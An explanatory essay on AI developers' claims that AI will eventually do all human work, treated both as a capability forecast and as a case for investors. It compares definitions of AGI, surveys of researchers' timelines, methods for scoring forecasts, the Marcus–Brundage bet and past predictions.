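# AI that can do everything humans can do: developers' claim as a forecast and as a case for investors

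## What AI developers say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. Definitions differ between companies, and sometimes change from month to month within one company. Four developers come up most often in discussions of it: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Leaders of all four have said publicly that AI will match or surpass people at most things or at everything. The broadest version of this, the full-automation claim, is that AI, with robots where needed, will eventually be able to do all human work.

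AI developers say they are building AI that can do everything humans can do. This is a prediction about a technology and, separately, one of the reasons investors hear for paying very high prices for shares in the companies that develop it.

### The speakers' own words

In its charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took this as a plan to make machines smarter than people, but OpenAI had chosen a test of economic output, which a system could pass without resembling a human mind. OpenAI set no target date in the charter and wrote only that the timeline "remains uncertain".

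In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that the goal was to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that he wrote less about a future AGI than the charter had, and more about who holds power in the present. In June, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and called such a future unfulfilling and dangerous. They did not claim that full automation is impossible. They listed three goals for the company: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

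On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the remark with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Brockman did not use. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, explains that the contract was an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and concludes that AGI has become a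 marketing term. Altman may agree. Days before the launch, he reportedly told a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term". This quotation is less reliable than the others because it comes from Hermes (2026), *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a machine-written blog post that draws on the Guardian.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a much more demanding standard. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2026) at Davos in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system that can show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new kind of art, as Picasso did, and not just solve a hard equation. Hassabis also included "physical intelligence", with elite athletes as the measure, and said that existing systems were nowhere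 near any of this. Kantrowitz had told him that Altman wished everyone could agree that AGI was already behind us. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis answered, and he objected to turning AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain.

By the autumn, Hassabis expected AGI much sooner but had hardly changed his definition of it. In September, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported the laboratory's view that AGI is close, along with its new institute for studying what comes afterwards. In October, *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal profile in which Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, compared with the five to ten he had given Kantrowitz. He still defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala's account does not mention the athletes, but a second-hand summary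 may simply have left them out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worded the claim in several ways. At Davos in January 2025 he spoke of AI systems "better than almost all humans at almost everything", as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. A year later, in an essay on the dangers of powerful AI, he wrote that AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, "which is not certain". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes that condition, but people often leave it out when they repeat the line. In February 2026 he called it "possible, maybe even likely" that AI would one day outperform people at almost everything, and Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026) includes physical work in that. The same month he made a narrower claim at India's AI Impact Summit,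 which The American Bazaar (2026) paraphrased as AI surpassing most humans in most cognitive tasks.

Musk talks about jobs rather than intelligence. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, he predicted that "work will be optional", as Rogelberg (2025) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. (The magazine's page is now dated January 2026.) He compared future work to growing vegetables, which some people do because they enjoy it, even though going to the shop is easier (Fortune, 2026). Quartz quotes him putting the timing loosely at "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that". In March 2026, replying on X to a post about which occupations are most exposed to AI, he wrote that "all jobs will be optional" and that there would be "universal high income". This version, reported in Stocktwits' *'All Jobs Will Be Optional,'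 Elon Musk Says* (2026), gives no date.

The statements sound alike, and newspapers often treat them as one prediction. Their scope differs a good deal.

| Speaker and date | How much | Physical work | Better than whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | No separate mention | "Humans" |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All cognitive capabilities | Yes, up to elite sport | A match for the most gifted people in history |
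| Amodei, essay, January 2026 | "Essentially everything" | Not spelled out | "Humans" |
| Amodei, India summit, February 2026 | Most cognitive tasks | No | Most humans |
| Musk, November 2025 and March 2026 | All jobs | Yes, through robots | No comparison; people no longer need to work |

Software could do accounting, legal drafting, programming and most other paid work better than people without ever producing an idea on the level of general relativity. It would be AGI under OpenAI's charter but not under Hassabis's definition. Brockman and Hassabis could therefore agree on everything Astra can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

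Musk's prediction, unlike the others, depends on more than advances in AI. Work becomes optional only if machines can do it and people receive an income without working, which is presumably why "universal high income" appears in the same post. Altman expects nearly the opposite. In a July 2026 interview, according to the Chinese summary *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he pointed out that the four-hour working week never came despite technological progress, and said that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

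### Aim, forecast and narrative

Suppose the head of an AI company says, "We are building AI that will do all human work." This is a fair composite of the statements quoted in the previous pages, though nobody used those exact words. A listener can take it in three ways.

AI developers can state an aim, which they may sincerely hold and never achieve. OpenAI's charter is mostly a statement of this kind. It says that OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to achieve it, and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI could therefore succeed by its own standard while its investors gained little, because a competitor had built the product and collected the revenue.

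The same words can be a capability forecast, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do, by when and with what probability. Whether a forecast turns out true doesn't depend on the speaker's sincerity. The composite sentence is a poor forecast because it gives neither a date nor a probability, so someone could repeat it every year and never be proved wrong. Amodei's essay comes closer to a usable forecast. He names the assumption behind his prediction, admits that it could fail, and gives a rough period.

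The claim can also work as a valuation narrative, an account of the future that serves to justify a company's price, whether or not it is true. In this role, it helps the person making it if it brings in capital, attracts staff, or makes a large loss look like a sensible investment. In a mild example from his April text, Altman concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird (compute is the processing power that AI runs on), and explains it by the company's belief in "a future of universal prosperity". He was not addressing shareholders, but they would need the same kind of reasoning, since present spending makes sense only in light of an expected future. In July, on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he came closer to giving a figure for that future. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the episode, he called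 AGI "very close" and argued that a modest profit on trillions of dollars in revenue would pay for training the models.

Altman may still be right. A story that supports a company's valuation can be accurate, and the most durable ones probably are. Listeners go wrong when they check one thing about the claim and then rely on it for another. A journalist decides that a founder is sincere and reports the prediction as credible. A fund manager becomes convinced that AGI is coming and buys shares in a company that may not be the one to profit from it. Sceptics make the same kind of mistake when they conclude that the technology will not work because the founder has shares to sell.

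### Why it matters in 2026

For most of the past decade, only venture funds, large technology companies and a few other private investors had to put a price on these statements. That changed in June 2026, when SpaceX, which had taken over xAI in February, went public. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own a small part of an AI developer whose founder expects all jobs to become optional. Anthropic filed in October for its own initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. OpenAI is also preparing to list, and a headline of 5 October on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page refers to "OpenAI's delayed IPO". Before selling shares in this way in the United States, a company must file a prospectus, known as Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law holds the company to what it writes there more strictly than to what its leaders say at conferences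 such as Davos. Buyers have to decide how much to pay for a business whose leaders say its product will do most of what people do for a living, a claim that could make almost any price look low if it is true.

One of two common explanations for the developers' claim is that they believe it. OpenAI published its definition in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, when it had little to sell. Hassabis, according to the profile that Kanchwala relays, has wanted since childhood to build an AI that could answer basic questions in science. Amodei put his prediction in an essay of warnings, including one that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which someone trying to sell AI would not obviously choose to emphasize. On this explanation, the developers raise money because they believe they can build such systems and need to pay for the enormous amounts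 of computing power involved, and they tell investors what they tell everyone else.

On the other reading, developers make the claim because it brings in money. Brockman announced the AGI era at a product launch, and Musk made his forecast at an investment forum. A company that never defines AGI can also declare it close, or already here, whenever that is convenient. Hassabis gave this view some support when Kantrowitz asked him about advertising in chatbots. "Actions speak louder than words," he said, and wondered why a company that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with ads. The question is fair, but Hassabis is not a neutral observer, since he competes with OpenAI and works for a company that depends on advertising revenue. Selling ads is also weaker evidence of doubt than it looks, because a developer that expects AGI in three years still has to pay for electricity until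 then.

The claim can be both a forecast and a case for investors. Altman can believe what he says about AGI and also need investors to believe it, and the more firmly he believes it, the more money he has reason to raise. His motive also doesn't show whether AGI will arrive. Even if he is exaggerating OpenAI's prospects, AGI may still come, perhaps from Google.

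## What "everything humans can do" could mean

No single person can do everything humans can do. A skilled surgeon may be bad at plumbing, and most people can do neither job. A developer who promises AI that can do "everything humans can do" may mean that it will match every person in the field they know best, or only that it will match one reasonably able adult. Those would be very different systems, and the phrase is ambiguous in other ways too.

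In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026), Fridman had proposed an unusual test of whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. The two answers are consistent because they address different questions, but only the first made headlines.

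### What the phrase leaves open

An occupation combines many tasks with responsibility for the result, so software could do one of those tasks better than any human and still be unable to do the job. Reading a chest scan for signs of a tumour, for example, is only one of a radiologist's tasks. A radiologist also decides whether a doubtful shadow justifies a biopsy, talks to the surgeon who disagrees, and is accountable when a reading is wrong.

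An AI that is good at each task in an occupation may still fail at the occupation as a whole. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that if recent trends continue, language models will complete most text-based work tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at "minimally sufficient quality". In a hypothetical job with twenty such tasks a day, all of which must be done correctly, a model with 97% success per task would get through a day without an error 54% of the time (0.97 to the power of 20), if failures are independent and nobody catches mistakes. At 88%, it would do so about 8% of the time. In real jobs, some errors can be caught because people check their work and machines can check theirs, but an employer can't judge from a success rate for separate tasks whether to hand over the job.

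Taken literally, "everything humans can do" includes physical work, such as plumbing and much of nursing. A nurse calculates doses, but also lifts patients, finds veins and notices when someone looks worse than an hour ago. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers in autumn 2023 when machines would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers thought a machine would more likely than not be able to fold laundry within ten years, but that it would take 17 years for the chance of one being able to wire a new house to reach 50%. Old houses, where plumbers and electricians spend much of their time, are harder because the pipes and cables are not where the plans show them.

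A definition of AGI that includes robotics can still be too easy to meet in other ways. The forecasting site Metaculus uses such a definition, which 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, criticizes as both too strict and too loose. Robots lag behind software, so an AI that could do remote office jobs might fail the test. But the definition leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, so an AI might also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

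The claim also depends on which humans AI is compared with. "As good as the average person" is a high bar for recognising faces or walking downstairs, but a very low one for reading medical scans, which the average person cannot do at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing AI with professionals. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is unusually careful, but a footnote in the same article sets a higher standard, describing AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

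Developers usually talk as if one system will do everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is unlikely to be the best design. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins so well because its makers built it only for that. They would not expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to match a specialist at either task, unless it contained specialist systems. Whether one system or many replace workers will matter little to those workers, but it should matter a great deal to shareholders. A single system that does all work would bring its owner revenue from every industry, while specialised systems could belong to many different companies.

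Definitions also differ on price. Grace and colleagues count a task only when machines can do it more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as a person. A robot nurse that cost five times a nurse's wage would fall within that limit, but few hospitals would buy it.

Finally, the work people do changes over time. There were no radiologists in 1890, because Röntgen didn't discover X-rays until 1895. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects the jobs of the future to be "radically different", and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A machine that could do every job that existed in 2025 might therefore leave people with plenty to do. To do all human work for good, it would also have to learn new jobs as they appeared, at least as fast as people learn them.

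### Work that people want from a person

Some roles depend on who fills them as well as on skill. A machine might weigh evidence better than twelve citizens, but it would not be a jury, because a jury consists of citizens. Under Catholic rules only an ordained man can celebrate Mass, so a robot that recited every word perfectly would not have celebrated it. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human for many years, but people still follow the world championship because they want to see which person wins. A machine might one day feed a child, help with homework and drive to football practice without being the child's mother.

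One way to identify such work is to ask whether the customer would mind learning afterwards that a machine had done it. Most patients would presumably accept a correct reading of a scan from software, but a chess fan would feel cheated to learn that the champion had taken his moves from a computer. One of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey was writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a star such as Taylor Swift. A machine that did this would complete the task as the survey defines it, but many fans would not want the song because Swift hadn't written it. Nursing includes both kinds of work, since some patients care very much who sits with them at night but few care who calculates the dose.

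Such work refutes the claim that AI will do all human work if the claim is taken literally, since one exception is enough to disprove a claim about everything. But no machine can be the human world champion at chess because of what the words mean, not because of a limit on AI's abilities. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as jury service. Excluding these aspects makes the forecast narrower, but it is still worth making.

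However, a forecaster has to set limits on the exception beforehand. Otherwise someone who predicted AI doctors by 2035 could explain a failure by saying that patients prefer people, and a sceptic could use the same excuse to dismiss a success. Some of the limits will also change. A legislature could abolish juries or allow software to sit on them, although no law could make a chess program human. The exception may not be small in money terms either. If machines make most goods and services cheap, people may spend more of their income on whatever they still want from other people. AI could then be capable of all the work outside the exception, while the companies that sell it had a smaller market than "all human work" suggests. Musk's hobby gardeners are a different case, because a machine can grow vegetables well even if some people garden for pleasure.

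### One survey, two dates

A survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023 showed how much the wording matters. The group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues in the previous year. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The team released the results as a preprint in January 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

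AI Impacts asked 1,714 of these researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which requires machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude anything that gives humans an inherent advantage, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

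In the averaged forecast, machines had a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For outperforming people in every occupation, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. Earlier waves of the survey had produced equally strange gaps between the two forecasts.

| Year of survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
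| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. The questions were assigned at random, so it is unlikely that the optimists all happened to get the one about tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" and suggest some possible explanations. One is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently because it is worded differently. Framing had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers asked for the year when the automation of tasks would reach a given probability put the even-odds date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

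The survey also set up the two questions differently. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but respondents would have had to expect a very long disruption for that to explain the 69-year gap.

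In the preprint, Grace and colleagues mention two further possibilities that the journal version leaves out. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". That would lead them to name manual trades as the last to be automated, but the most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by scientific ones (77). People who work in AI seem to think their own jobs are especially hard to automate, or at least those jobs come to mind especially easily.

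Alternatively, respondents may have answered when machines would take over the jobs rather than when they could, despite the instruction. A similar misreading in a report for the research organisation RAND gives this some support. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the occupations question as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but it asks only when machines could do the jobs. Language models drafted most of that report and RAND's staff checked it. If both can misread the question with the paper in front of them, a researcher filling in a survey can too.

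AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 the *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, treat the 2023 survey as the latest large one on the subject. Other surveys have followed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports one from the autumn in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

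The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026 is the nearest thing to an update on dates, but its respondents and question were different. The question covered only non-physical work, so the results don't update the 2116 figure. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to roughly the late 2050s.

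### Whether general intelligence is a coherent target

Some researchers think better wording won't help, because the idea itself is confused. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution equipped people to survive, which is why walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are all bad at it. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They conclude that a truly general AI is impossible, and that an AI that does a limited range of things shouldn't be called general.

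Hassabis and Musk had already objected to this argument in December 2025. They said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

LeCun and his co-authors have a point about the word "general", but the developers' claim doesn't depend on it. The tasks humans can do are a tiny part of all possible problems, most of which nobody would ever want solved, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that can do everything humans can. The goal they propose instead, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is an AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. This is more ambitious than what most developers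 promise. LeCun and his co-authors disagree with the big laboratories more about how to build such AI and what to call it than about whether machines could do human work.

Their complaint about measurement is harder to answer. They say a good definition should let someone check progress, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't, because a tester would have to try the system on an ever-growing set of tasks. They would instead measure how fast a system learns new skills, but only for tasks with "utility". They admit that they haven't defined utility precisely, so a tester would still not know which skills to try.

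Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal for a whole field. Two of the six traps they name matter most here. In the "illusion of consensus", people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. "Generality debt" is the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and the paper lists eight meanings of "generality" that researchers use, often without saying which. They also warn of "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers can pursue their own version of a goal while outsiders believe the system has achieved another. For example, an investor might take "AGI" to mean a system that can do all human work when the company means good software for office tasks.

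Others have tried to define AGI exactly. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers, and proposes grades like those for self-driving cars. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that AGI should match a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, which they took from a well-tested psychological model. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scored 57% on this measure. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a similar taxonomy of ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition. As Kahn describes it, a system would have to do at least as well in all ten as the median adult in a representative sample of people with at least a secondary education.

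These proposals show that AGI can have a testable definition, but not that such a definition captures the developers' claim. The median adult has a memory, pays attention and understands other people, but can't do a radiologist's job. Two months before Google DeepMind's paper appeared, the company's chief executive had set the standard for AGI at Einstein and Picasso. By 2023, according to press reports that Kahn cites, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits can be checked, but a company might earn that much with AI that does only a few things very well, or fall short because competitors sold equally capable AI for less.

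Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect better definitions to fall short because people already attach so many hopes and fears to the term, though they concede that they can't rule out one that works. They are probably right, but a forecaster can avoid the term and state which work the machines will do, how well and at what price.

### Three precise versions of the claim

Six choices with two options each would give 64 versions, most of them uninteresting. FutureSearch, which compares researchers' forecasts over time, uses a short version in which most purely cognitive labour is automatable "at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". That is good enough for comparing forecasts but doesn't specify how much "most" is. Three longer versions cover most of the range between the cautious developers' claims and Musk's. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the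 same data still disagree widely when the definition is fixed, so precise wording won't end the argument. Each version also needs a date and a probability.

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation that existed in 2025, AI systems on the market can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. This is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, except that different systems may do different jobs. Amodei's statement at the India summit was a weaker relative of it, since he compared AI with most humans and not with good professionals.

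2. For every occupation that existed in 2025, physical ones included, it is possible to build machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers, apart from anything that depends on the worker being human. This is close to the occupations question in the AI Impacts survey, and is the full-automation claim for existing jobs.

3. Version 2 is true, and whenever people invent a new kind of paid work, a well-funded laboratory could build machines within a year that do it better and more cheaply too, with the same exception. Musk's "all jobs will be optional" needs this version if he means the jobs of the future as well as today's.

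## When the claim can be tested, and how earlier predictions came out

On 8 October 2026 Nathan Benaich, of the investment firm Air Street Capital, published his yearly report on the state of AI, with nine predictions for the next twelve months. The last was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich didn't define AGI, so nobody can tell what would make the prediction correct. In other respects Benaich is more careful than most. He grades his own predictions every autumn, and when one has several conditions he checks all of them. By his own grading, two of the previous ten came true, five came partly true and three failed.

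### What a forecast has to fix

To score a prediction about AI, we need to know which system it refers to, which tasks the system must do, how well, at what cost, by what date, with what probability, and who decides whether it happened. "AI will do everything humans can do" specifies none of these. The seven steps below turn it into a forecast, using answers that follow the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and survey. Another forecaster could choose differently at every step.

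1. The system is AI that customers can buy. A prototype that only its developer has seen doesn't count, because nobody else could check it.
2. The tasks are at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Plumbing drops out here, along with a large part of what Musk has promised.
3. The standard is a professional at the 90th percentile, as professionals performed in 2025. Without a fixed year the standard would rise as people got better at their jobs with AI's help.
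4. Running the AI may cost up to five times as much as paying a person.
5. The deadline is the end of 2039.
6. The probability is 20%. That is a quarter of the experts' 80% chance of AGI before 2100, because they gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 if it does come.
7. The institute's panel decides. AGI exists once more than half of the panellists agree that it does.

The finished forecast is a 20% chance that, by the end of 2039, most of the panel will agree that AI on the market outperforms very good professionals at nearly all the desk work of 2025, for no more than five times the price. This is a much smaller claim than the original, but it can be checked in January 2040.

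Each way of judging whether AGI exists has drawbacks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One man's opinion is easy to look up, but he may have an unusual standard or change his mind. A vote by a large panel depends less on any one person, though panellists can still raise their standards as machines improve, perhaps without noticing. A test score needs no judge, but a system that scores well can still do the job badly.

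### What "eventually" means

The claim that AI will be able to do everything humans can do has no deadline. Building such machines would prove it true, but evidence at any given date cannot refute it, because the machines could still be built later.

The claim still contradicts the view that some job will always be beyond machines, and finding a physical or mathematical reason for such a limit would refute it. Forecasters can also assign probabilities to the claim coming true by different dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points from a survey rather than a single year. For AI Impacts' own survey, with the questions about tasks and occupations combined, it suggests a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

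Once a forecast that AGI will arrive "eventually" has probabilities attached, years without AGI can count against it. Suppose one person held the median views of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. That person would see a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 (75% of 80%), a 20% chance of it between 2065 and 2100, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. If 2065 ended without AGI, the last two possibilities would be equally likely. The chance of AGI before 2100 would then have dropped from 80% to 50%, and someone who still said 80% would need a new reason for it.

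### How to score a probability

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. To judge such forecasts, most people use a score that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the forecast as a probability p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences over N forecasts:

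Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Scores range from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Suppose two people each forecast whether AI will reach ten milestones by the end of next year. The confident one gives every milestone a 95% chance and the cautious one gives each 70%. When a milestone is reached, the confident forecaster adds 0.0025 (0.05 squared) to their total and the cautious one adds 0.09. When a milestone is missed, the confident forecaster adds 0.9025 and the cautious one adds 0.49.

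| Milestones reached | Confident forecaster (95%) | Cautious forecaster (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.0925 | 0.13 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.1825 | 0.17 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.2725 | 0.21 |

A confident forecaster does better than a cautious one if nine milestones are reached, but not if only eight are. If only seven are reached, the confident forecaster would have done better by giving each milestone a 50% chance.

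Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If someone believes the chance is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. An executive who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 but says 90% should expect a score 0.09 worse than if they had said 60%.

The leaders of AI companies rarely give probabilities, so their statements usually can't be scored this way. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He was wrong, and his score is 0.30 if "probably" meant 55% and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

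### A bet with agreed terms

Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, settled most of these details before they argued about the answer. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on 30 December 2024 on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

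1. follow a new film, plot twists and jokes included, and summarise it accurately
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without inventing anything
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
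7. write books, fiction and non-fiction, of the quality that wins a Pulitzer Prize
8. write a screenplay of the quality that wins an Oscar
9. make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus had included in earlier proposals. They wouldn't count a separate system for each of the ten tasks, but they allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides whether each task is feasible, so Brundage doesn't lose a task merely because no company built the product.

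If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). Brundage and Marcus ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, since he would take his side of the bet at almost any level of doubt. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

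Brundage can miss two tasks and still win. Three of the ten require work of prize-winning quality, so he needs the AI to complete at least one of them, and the judges will have to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. The maths task was revised after the bet was made. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it. It then became a test on 20 papers that build only on mathematics already in computer-checkable libraries, or close to it, and the AI has to get all 20 right.

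The bet is still open, with almost thirteen months to go. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That was long before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Those solutions must help Brundage with the tenth task, and may help with the ninth if the judges accept a proof as a scientific discovery.

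### Predictions and outcomes since 1960

The table below includes predictions that AI would soon do a great deal and predictions that it wouldn't. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest is summary.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960 or 1965 | Machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Wrong |
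| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine far better than the cleverest person at all intellectual work was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | 2000 | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Wrong about the need for radiologists; "better" had no agreed test |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2025 | Much too low: it happened in July 2025 |
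| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
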